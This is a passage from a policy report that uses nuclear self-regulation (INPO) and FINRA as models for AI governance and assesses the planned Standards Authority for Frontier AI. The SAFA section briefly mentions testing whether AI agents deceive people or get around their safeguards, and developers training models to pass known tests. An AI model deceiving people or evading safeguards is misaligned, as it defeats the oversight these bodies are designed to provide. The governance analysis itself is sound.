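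Austin resigned on 3 February, five days after forwarding the letter, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The company was also under pressure from sources other than INPO. Pennsylvania's governor had petitioned the NRC for public hearings the week before, and the shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million. The NRC later proposed a fine of $1.25 million, the largest in its history, and smaller fines for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The newspaper's *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the NRC let the plant restart once its staff judged that the company had dealt with the "root causes". One reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

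Peer pressure eventually worked at Peach Bottom, but only after more than two years of private warnings had achieved little. The same criticism influenced the directors far more once the plant was closed and losing money, and only the NRC had the power to close it.

### Davis-Besse

Peach Bottom fell well below the industry's own standards, and peers are good at recognising that kind of failure. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, however, the industry shared the mistake. In March 2002, a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel tipped to one side while staff were repairing it. Beside it they found a cavity where acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the cooling water in.

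The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage to the reactor's lid was preventable. A French plant had found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid in 1991. Two years later, groups of American plant owners judged that cracks running along a nozzle posed little danger, and that routine checks would reveal any corrosion of the lid long before it became dangerous. The NRC agreed without verifying several of their main assumptions. Yet some NRC staff knew of tests indicating that acid from leaks too small for the plants' instruments to measure could remove about four inches of steel a year.

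In 2001, after another plant discovered more dangerous cracks, the NRC asked vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until the plant refuelled in the spring, and the NRC let it run until 16 February. The task force blamed the plant, the NRC and the wider industry for failing to follow up on what they knew.

In a confidential report on Davis-Besse, leaked to the New York Times in November 2002, INPO blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that the problem might extend to other plants, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). The judgement was frank but came after the damage. Inspectors on loan from other plants share the industry's assumptions, so they may overlook a danger that everyone underestimates. Similarly, AI developers who relied on the same tests could all miss the same capability.

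In the summer of 1984 an NRC team reviewed how the Davis-Besse plant was managed, but did not detect the weaknesses that later disabled the system supplying water to its steam generators. NRC staff considered INPO's evaluations similar to these reviews, though more comprehensive. GAO reports that the NRC then replaced the reviews with inspections of the equipment itself. By the same reasoning, an AI inspectorate would have to test the models as well as read the companies' procedures.

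### What the safety record can prove

Camacho reports that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since INPO's founding. He also cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Jeff Place, the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed, says that just under 70% of the plants he deals with, some of them abroad, now need only INPO's lightest level of monitoring, and that the target is 90% by 2030. Over the ten years from 2020, INPO also aims to halve the number of events that could be precursors to more serious ones, and Place says the industry has beaten its target every year.

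These figures do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO set the recent targets and judges whether plants meet them. Serious accidents are so rare that a long run without one is weak evidence, and Davis-Besse came close to having one. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare them with.

Factors other than INPO could also explain the industry's improvement. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the accident led to more regulation and stricter enforcement, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that the NRC's reforms helped make the industry relatively safe. Utilities also had a commercial motive, since restarting a plant after even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million by Place's estimate. Place gives the utilities "the bulk of the credit".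 The MIT study is the best evidence that INPO itself made a difference, though it measured reliability more directly than safety.

### Proposals to copy the model

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) examined voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford study based on regulatory documents, incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. They drew four lessons from each industry and used them to develop five recommendations for AI consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary schemes can play an important part in governing AI because they use the companies' expertise and resources.

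Ortega also recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). This would stop a company from deciding after an embarrassing event that the event didn't qualify. An industry body could take this modest step without new powers. But aviation and nuclear power both have strong public regulators, so neither is evidence of how well a voluntary scheme would work without one.

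Compulsory insurance is a more ambitious idea. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI developers have several reasons to take too little care. They are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and safety research is expensive while rivals share its benefits. A catastrophe could also cost more than a company is worth. A developer with assets of 40 can lose only 40 even if its model causes 4,000 in damage, so the threat of being sued for the rest does not deter it.

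Trout would therefore have governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, the developers would all belong to one specialised mutual insurer. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, much as nuclear utilities do under the Price-Anderson Act, so each would have reason to want the others inspected. The mutual could audit members, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. Trout would not let a company meet the requirement solely through an insurer it owns, since the company would then be checking its own work. He doesn't expect the mutual to form unless a government intervenes.

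Insurers do not always make their customers safer. As Trout acknowledges, critics have documented insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. A single mutual would at least have no competitor to undercut. But there is no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and an insurer owned by the leading developers could be lenient with them or charge newcomers too much. Trout's earlier paper suggests a government could regulate the premiums. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from wider use of such insurance, though he states it did not fund the research.

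### Where the comparison fails

For much of INPO's history, most utilities had regional monopolies and power plants rarely competed for customers, so a manager lost nothing by showing a visiting engineer how to prevent a valve failure. AI developers, by contrast, guard the information an inspector would need. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI would see training methods, unpublished test results and release plans that are valuable to her employer. An AI inspectorate could hire people with no ties to a rival, but they would lack some of the current expertise that makes INPO's borrowed staff useful.

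Competition also increases the reward for breaking a rule. If reaching the market first raises the gain in the example from 10 to 30, and the loss stays at 40, the chance of detection has to exceed three in four to deter a violation. RAND cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation is adequate for AI security.

INPO also benefited from the similarity of its members' technology. Most American reactors are water-cooled and use many of the same components, so a fault at one plant is often a useful warning to others. A jailbreak can also work on several companies' models, but developers train and protect their models differently and keep many of the details secret. An inspector would therefore find it harder to tell whether one company's safeguards were worse than another's or merely different.

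INPO now has trouble recruiting companies that resemble AI developers. Dozens of firms, many founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to build new types of reactor. Camacho found that only one of nine firms in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know what the NRC would require. Place told Gallier that new developers want to protect their designs and that INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements so that it can talk to them.

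The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors, and it gave Philadelphia Electric 36 hours to shut down the Peach Bottom reactor that was still running. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models but has no comparable power over their developers. An AI industry body modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could therefore give a developer the worst possible grade and have no regulator to turn to if the developer ignored it.

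Even a strong regulator may step back when the industry appears to be policing itself. In 1982 the NRC cut its special management inspections from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defended a plan for fewer inspections by citing the industry's robust safety culture. *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, had gone further and proposed "streamlining" the NRC's research and investigations offices and its inspector general. This can lead to regulatory capture. If INPO performs well, the NRC has a reason to inspect less, and utilities then have less to fear if they ignore INPO.

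The training of plant staff is a safer model for connecting an industry body to a national plan. NRC rules require utilities to train their staff properly, and INPO runs the system that accredits the training programmes. Each accreditation decision is made by a board of five people, three of them from outside the nuclear utilities. Programmes must renew their accreditation every six years. The NRC nominates some of the candidates from whom INPO selects the boards, and it reviews the process every year. An AI industry body could accredit developers' tests for biological capabilities in the same way, if a law required the tests and a government agency reviewed the body's work.

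## FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation that regulates broker-dealers, the American firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. It writes binding rules, examines its members, and fines or expels those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Unlike INPO, FINRA therefore has legal power over its members. People who want the AI industry to help regulate itself, including Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, often cite FINRA as a model.

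### From private club to compulsory membership

American brokers made rules for one another long before any agency regulated them. Twenty-four of them agreed in New York in 1792 to favour each other in trading and to charge customers at least a minimum commission. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and gave it authority over the stock exchanges. In 1938 the Maloney Act extended this arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, by letting them form associations and register them with the SEC. These brokers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers in 1939.

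The *Maloney Act* (1938) required an association to give its members fair representation in making its rules and choosing its officers. The current law (GovInfo) also requires at least one director to represent investors and the companies that issue securities. Any registered broker or dealer may generally join. Otherwise, established firms could keep a rival out of the market by refusing to admit it.

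Congress made membership in the association compulsory for almost all securities traders only in 1983, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recounts in a court brief against FINRA. The association merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 and became FINRA. Brokers have no other association to join, so expulsion from FINRA puts a firm out of business. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry, as Thomas explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). Thomas, a Harvard law student, wants Congress to set up a similar body for AI.

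### Money, examinations and penalties

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 individuals, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It had about 3,700 staff at the end of 2025, about 500 fewer than a year earlier. Regulatory fees, which depend mainly on a firm's income, trading and staff numbers, supplied 60% of FINRA's $1.66 billion operating revenue. The rest came from charges for services such as qualification exams and from work for other regulators. FINRA must file any new fee with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

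That revenue is about half a million dollars per member, roughly what the Frontier Model Forum receives from each of its six members. But the average FINRA firm has about 200 registered staff, while the Forum's members include some of the largest companies in the world.

In 2025, FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations, choosing firms by risk. At that rate, the average firm would wait more than three years between examinations, about twice as long as a nuclear plant waited between INPO visits in 1991. FINRA also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns. It barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235 others. It also suspended four firms and expelled one. It referred another 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or the police.

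The annual report puts the year's fines at $77.6 million, while FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* gives $74.2 million. About a third of either total came from a single $26 million fine on Robinhood Securities, which InvestmentNews highlights in *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. A regulator that depends on fines for income has a reason to impose too many, so FINRA excludes them from its operating budget and spends them only on approved purposes, such as investor education.

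### One rule from proposal to force

Until recently, FINRA could expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred it from doing this to the brokerage Alpine Securities. FINRA then drafted a rule that would delay such expulsions until the SEC had reviewed them.

FINRA cannot put a rule like this into force by itself. It files the text with the SEC and explains the rule's purpose. This rule was meant to bring FINRA's procedures into line with the court's ruling, according to FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*. The SEC invites public comment on substantial changes before it approves or rejects them, a process that often takes a few months. Minor changes can take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

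The proposal appeared to protect firms but not individual brokers, according to the law firm Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*. The amended rule is now in force, but the SEC could still close any such gap without waiting for FINRA, because the law lets it add to, delete from or abolish any FINRA rule. The SEC's power over its rules distinguishes FINRA from an industry body that merely consults the government.

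### Why supervision matters for antitrust

Agreements among competitors to set rules and punish violators normally raise antitrust concerns. Thomas argues that FINRA's members can safely agree on standards of conduct because Congress wrote the arrangement into law. The protection also depends on what FINRA's supervisor has the power to review.

Two Supreme Court cases show when a stock exchange's self-regulation is immune from antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their telephone connections to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The Court let the dealer sue under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the exchange's members had fixed the commissions they charged. The Court ruled that this was immune because the SEC had authority over the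 rates and had actively used it.

*Gordon* also shows that a supervised industry body can still harm customers. The minimum commission that brokers agreed on in 1792 survived in some form until 1975, including more than 40 years under the SEC. Supervision protected the members from lawsuits, but for most of those 40 years it did not protect customers from a cartel. An AI body that could delay a competitor's model would need a supervisor able to judge whether the delay would make anyone safer, and willing to refuse it if not.

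### Evidence on capture

The strongest evidence of collusion comes from Nasdaq, the stock market that FINRA's predecessor owned and regulated. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994, the economists Christie and Schultz found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents, and investors paid the difference. FINRA's predecessor had failed to stop a practice that benefited its own members. The SEC later required it to give the public more seats on its board, and FINRA's present structure comes partly from that change.

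FINRA's examiners missed two frauds that came to light around the end of 2008. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, had stolen billions of dollars from clients, and Allen Stanford had sold billions of dollars' worth of fraudulent certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua. FINRA's board appointed a committee to review how the examiners had missed them, and the committee reported in 2009 that FINRA's predecessor had received warnings about Stanford's certificates from several sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff had hesitated partly because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities and so fell within the association's authority. Examiners had regularly visited Madoff's brokerage, but his fraud was in his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no power to regulate. The committee still thought the examiners had missed signs worth following up.

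Capture may have contributed to these failures, but the limits of FINRA's authority explain them at least as well. The SEC, a government agency funded by Congress, also missed Madoff's fraud despite repeated and detailed tips. An AI body could face a similar limit if it had authority over publicly released models but not over those a company used internally.

The evidence on individual brokers is more mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public database and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA collects and publishes these records, yet its members still hire people whose records mark them as risky.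 The study cannot show whether a government agency would have barred more of them.

FINRA's enforcement has also been declining. A lawyer who tracks its cases told InvestmentNews that rising share prices and a shrinking number of firms explain part of the fall, and that FINRA has been settling more problems with firms informally. FINRA says this fixes problems sooner. In the same year, it returned $150 million to its members in rebates. The rebates came from a surplus, in a year when trading and investment returns were high, so they do not prove that FINRA underfunded its inspections to please its members. But a board that includes industry members decides how much FINRA spends on supervising the industry and how much it gives back.

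Defenders of self-regulation cite its expertise and funding. Member firms' staff sit on FINRA's committees and can serve as judges in some disciplinary cases, so people who know the business help to write and apply the rules. FINRA does not depend on Congress for its budget, and an AI body funded in the same way could pay market salaries, which government agencies struggle to do. According to Thomas, the SEC has repeatedly concluded that these advantages outweigh the risks of capture. But the SEC has an interest in that conclusion, since without FINRA it would have to examine the firms itself.

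FINRA changes rules faster than an agency does, but its disciplinary cases can be very slow. Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, spent ten years in proceedings before FINRA and the SEC, according to *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026), by the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a campaign group that supports him in the case. FINRA took four of those years to investigate and penalize him, and his first appeal to the SEC took another four. An AI developer would release many generations of models in ten years.

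### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

FINRA filed its complaint against Alpine, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, in 2019. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that the firm had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices. It ordered Alpine to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and to stop the violations. Alpine appealed within FINRA, and in October 2022 it also sued, claiming that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional. In April 2023 FINRA began the fast-track procedure to expel the firm, alleging more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine denies the allegations.

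Alpine's lawsuit relies on FINRA's mixed status. If FINRA is part of the government, the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint its officers, and FINRA must respect the rights of the people it accuses. If it is private, the private non-delegation doctrine allows it to exercise government power only under an agency's supervision.

The appeals court's ruling of November 2024 was narrow. The three judges agreed on the expulsion but split two to one on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). The dissenting judge objected that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. By then, FINRA's internal appeal council had ordered Alpine expelled in the original case, and Alpine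 had appealed that decision to the SEC.

On 23 April 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the lawsuit. She held that FINRA is private and "is subordinate to the SEC", which can rewrite its rules and review almost all its decisions. She also ruled that she had no jurisdiction over Alpine's claim to a jury trial, which the firm would have to bring directly in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). Alpine's lawyer told Financial Planning that the firm would appeal (*Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

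The courts have not settled the question. A second federal appeals court ruled for the regulators against a firm's owner but raised doubts about imposing penalties without a jury trial, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's power to impose fines through its own procedure, as Corso reported in *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (2026).

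FINRA's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the SEC controls FINRA's rules so fully that FINRA is really a government agency. The New Civil Liberties Alliance complains that the SEC hardly supervises FINRA's enforcement at all. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the SEC tightly controls FINRA's rules but steps in late in disciplinary cases. An AI body would be less open to challenge if its supervisor could step in before a penalty took effect.

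The rulings also limit how a government can guard against capture. Under the Supreme Court's test, a corporation is part of the government if a special law creates it to serve government objectives and the government permanently keeps the power to appoint most of its directors. FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026) uses this test to argue that FINRA is private. If Congress created an AI body and had officials choose most of its board, the industry would have less control over it, but developers could demand the constitutional protections that brokers do not get from FINRA.

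### A version for AI

The Frontier Model Forum already brings together most leading American developers, but Thomas argues that it lacks three features of FINRA: authority under a statute, compulsory membership and government oversight. He proposes that Congress create a new agency to supervise the Forum and require every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join. The Forum would then write binding rules on catastrophic risks, subject to the agency's approval.

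Suppose a new model scored above a set threshold on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons. The developer would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend and fine the developer, and if the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself. This would go beyond the common vocabulary the Forum has produced so far, because every member would have to respond to the same result in the same way.

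Compulsory membership would also address the clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks that depend on what rivals do, since the same rule would bind every member. But the law could compel only companies within its jurisdiction. A broker must register in the United States to trade for American customers, whereas a foreign developer can reach American users without registering, by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download.

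Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members and acknowledges that such a small group would concentrate power. He thinks officials could watch a dozen companies more closely than thousands, and that compliance costs would not keep newcomers out of a market where building a model already costs billions. But cost is only one barrier, and a compulsory testing period of several months could protect the market leader even from a well-funded challenger.

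A small membership also makes severe penalties harder to impose. FINRA can expel one of its 3,200 firms with little effect on the market, but suspending a leading AI developer could disrupt customers across the economy and perhaps the government's own work. Thomas would give each member a seat on the board, so with 12 members, the board would need at least 25 directors for a majority to be independent.

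The first three questions in this checklist match the features Thomas says the Forum lacks. The rest come from FINRA's powers and failures.

| Question for an AI body | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Does a law give it authority over its members? | Yes | No |
| Must every firm that poses the risk belong? | Almost every broker-dealer must | No; xAI and Chinese developers are outside |
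| Can a government agency reject or rewrite its rules? | Yes, the SEC can | No |
| Do outsiders hold most board seats? | Yes | No; the board consists of members' staff |
| Can it inspect members and penalise them? | Yes | No |
| Can a member appeal to someone outside the body? | Yes, to the SEC and then the courts | It imposes no penalties |
| Does its authority cover every activity where the danger can arise? | No; Madoff's advisory business was outside it | It has no authority over any activity |
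| Can an agency act if the body does not? | Yes, the SEC can bring its own cases | No agency supervises it |

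## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would write common safety standards for the developers of the most capable models. The plan grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for an AI counterpart to FINRA. Hassabis wanted the federal government to oversee the body, but the three companies intend to start without federal oversight.

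### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body that would test frontier models before release. The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and decide what scores count as frontier. Any organisation whose model reached those scores would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it published the model's weights. Models that scored lower, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

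A Frontier Lab would hand over its model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was at stake. It would also check whether AI agents tried to deceive people or get around their safeguards. Hassabis suggested revising the tests about every three months at first. Developers would be consulted on the early versions, but he wanted the body eventually to have its own secret tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them without making it safer.

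All this would be voluntary at first, so a developer could release a model even if it did badly in the tests. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could comply by giving the body only three. Hassabis expected formal rules to follow quickly once the tests had proved reliable. A frontier model would then have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share terms and tests but decide separately what to do about the results, and they would lose that freedom if passing became compulsory.

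Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to tighten its demands if the danger grew, up to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". He did not explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or whether a company could refuse to take part.

Industry would supply most of the money, enough to hire leading researchers and pay for large-scale testing. Hassabis wrote that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), describing a board with an independent majority. He hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

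The companies had a commercial reason to want such a body. In June an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Axios reports that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. A test with known rules and a 30-day limit would be much easier to plan around. Within a day of the proposal's publication, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Elon Musk's support was the most surprising, since xAI has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum.

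### An agency or an international forum

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a June essay for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, recounts that he returned to the idea in a second essay on 30 November. He suggested that Congress consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Under his proposals, the government could have authority to block training as well as releases.

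The power over training is an important difference from Hassabis's design, which mainly covers models intended for release. A model that a company keeps for its own use would not need to pass Hassabis's test, even if hundreds of copies of it were writing the company's code. Ya Libnan cites an Axios report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If those employees are right, a test before release would miss the models that most need an outside check.

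In a newspaper article in early July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an international forum led by the United States. OpenAI had also published a plan for domestic law in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that this plan would turn several states' AI laws into a federal one, stop the states from adding their own, and strengthen CAISI. A forum of governments could deal with developers outside American jurisdiction, which neither Hassabis's body nor Amodei's agency could easily do. But a forum has no direct power over companies, so each government would still need a domestic body to carry out what the forum agreed.

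The three designs can therefore fit together, and Altman supported Hassabis's proposal as well as his own. The main disagreement is over who has the authority to refuse a release. An agency could refuse without the industry's permission, but it would need an act of Congress and have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. A self-regulatory organisation could use industry money to hire faster, but it would have to restrain the companies funding it.

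Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, raises another objection to an agency, favouring independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. The June freeze gives this argument some weight, since an administration that can switch models on and off by order might use that power for reasons other than safety. However, a body can be independent of the president without being independent of the industry.

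### How the plan lost its supervisor

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

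Nine days later, The Information published *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). People familiar with the plan told the publication that the companies were going ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Most of what the public knows about SAFA comes from these unnamed sources, so the details could be wrong or out of date.

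*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a summary of The Information's reporting for a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of why the government dropped out. The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to too little support inside the administration. Both accounts can be true, since an administration that was already divided would have been easier for two prominent executives to discourage.

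李 reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. A private body may therefore come first, with federal supervision to follow. By contrast, the SEC already existed when Congress let brokers form their own associations in 1938, and could supervise them from the start. If SAFA comes first, its founders will have chosen its staff, its tests and its definition of a frontier model before any supervisor arrives. An agency with little expertise would find it easier to adopt those choices than to reconsider them.

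### Tasks, candidates and the overlap with CAISI

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing pledges, and certify auditors. The reported list does not include coordinating a slowdown.

The work on pledges is most relevant to whether an industry body can coordinate the companies' frameworks. Anthropic's policy, for example, mostly requires a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, and two honest reviewers could disagree about whether an argument is strong. SAFA might replace that requirement with a list of questions the company must answer in its argument, the evidence each answer needs, and a person outside the company to judge the argument. The company could still choose its own safeguards but could no longer decide alone whether they were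 good enough.

Certified auditors could also help OpenAI and Anthropic apply the clauses in their frameworks that depend on what rivals do. If an auditor examined all three founders by the same method and each could see the results, they would not have to guess what the others were doing. They would still lack this information about developers outside SAFA, whose actions can also trigger both companies' clauses.

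Common rules on incidents would need to specify what counts as an incident, how soon a company must report it and who receives the report. The recipient matters most for a national plan, because if reports go only to SAFA, the government might learn of a serious failure no sooner than it does now.

The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

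These names would give SAFA credibility with both political parties and with researchers. They also show how few people have the necessary expertise and no ties to the companies or the government office involved. Christiano's positions, for example, connect him to one of SAFA's founders and to the office whose work SAFA might duplicate. Requiring advisers to withdraw from decisions about organisations they serve would address much of this conflict of interest, but SAFA would lose their advice on the cases they know best.

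The founders have not settled whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt it has the resources for increasingly complex tests, and some want SAFA to add more. One sensible division would have SAFA write the methods and certify the testers, while CAISI ran the tests that need government secrets, such as those on nuclear weapons. It would be less sensible to let developers choose whichever of the two was more lenient. If industry did the testing, the government might also cut CAISI's budget, much as the NRC cut its management inspections once INPO existed.

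OpenAI also supports other arrangements. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs Appia, an effort to turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors, and repeats the company's call for a stronger CAISI. Overlapping bodies could be useful if they divided the work, but competing standards could let a developer choose which one to satisfy.

### Where the plan stood in early December

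No major news organisation had reported the launch of SAFA by 4 December 2026, so it is best regarded as a plan that was still within its timetable. Hassabis had hoped for a working body before the end of the year, but that looked unlikely.

The authority's possible founders were still making proposals and had not announced an institution. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, and for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Amodei published his second essay the same day. Ya Libnan observes that eleven weeks after his first, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

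Companies that signed the White House accord, a voluntary September agreement, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SAFA's founders are among them and, because of the delay, will probably choose their auditors before SAFA can certify any. SAFA would then be under pressure to approve the firms its founders had already hired.

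### SAFA against the FINRA checklist

Hassabis and the three companies took FINRA as their model. The table uses the questions drawn from FINRA's powers and failures to examine Hassabis's proposal and SAFA as its founders were planning it in September.

| Question | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Does a law give it authority over its members? | Not at first; later a model would have to pass before US deployment | No |
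| Must every firm that poses the risk belong? | Eventually, if its model is frontier-class | No; membership rules undecided |
| Can an agency reject or rewrite its rules? | Federal oversight, with unspecified powers | No |
| Do outsiders hold most board seats? | Yes, according to Hassabis's interview | Unknown |
| Can it inspect members and penalise them? | It could test models, and later keep them off the market | Testing undecided; no stated penalties |
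| Can a member appeal to someone outside? | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Does it cover every activity where danger can arise? | Mainly models nearing release | Mainly models nearing release, plus incidents |
| Can an agency act if the body does not? | Unspecified | No agency supervises it |

As currently planned, SAFA would have industry funding and expertise like FINRA's, but not its federal supervision or legal authority. It would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum with an auditing programme added. That would still be progress, because the Forum has no common system of outside checks on whether its members follow their frameworks.

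The government has some power to act when a company does not, as the June order against Anthropic showed. But no rule ties the use of that power to SAFA's findings, so officials who received a bad report would have to improvise a response.

SAFA's lack of a supervising agency also weakens its position under antitrust law. The Supreme Court's stock exchange cases tied antitrust immunity to the SEC's power of review, but no agency would review agreements among SAFA's three competing founders. Publishing a test method would carry little antitrust risk, while refusing to certify a rival or agreeing on when to hold back models would carry much more. That risk may be one reason SAFA's reported tasks don't include the slowdown power.

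### Two meanings of capture

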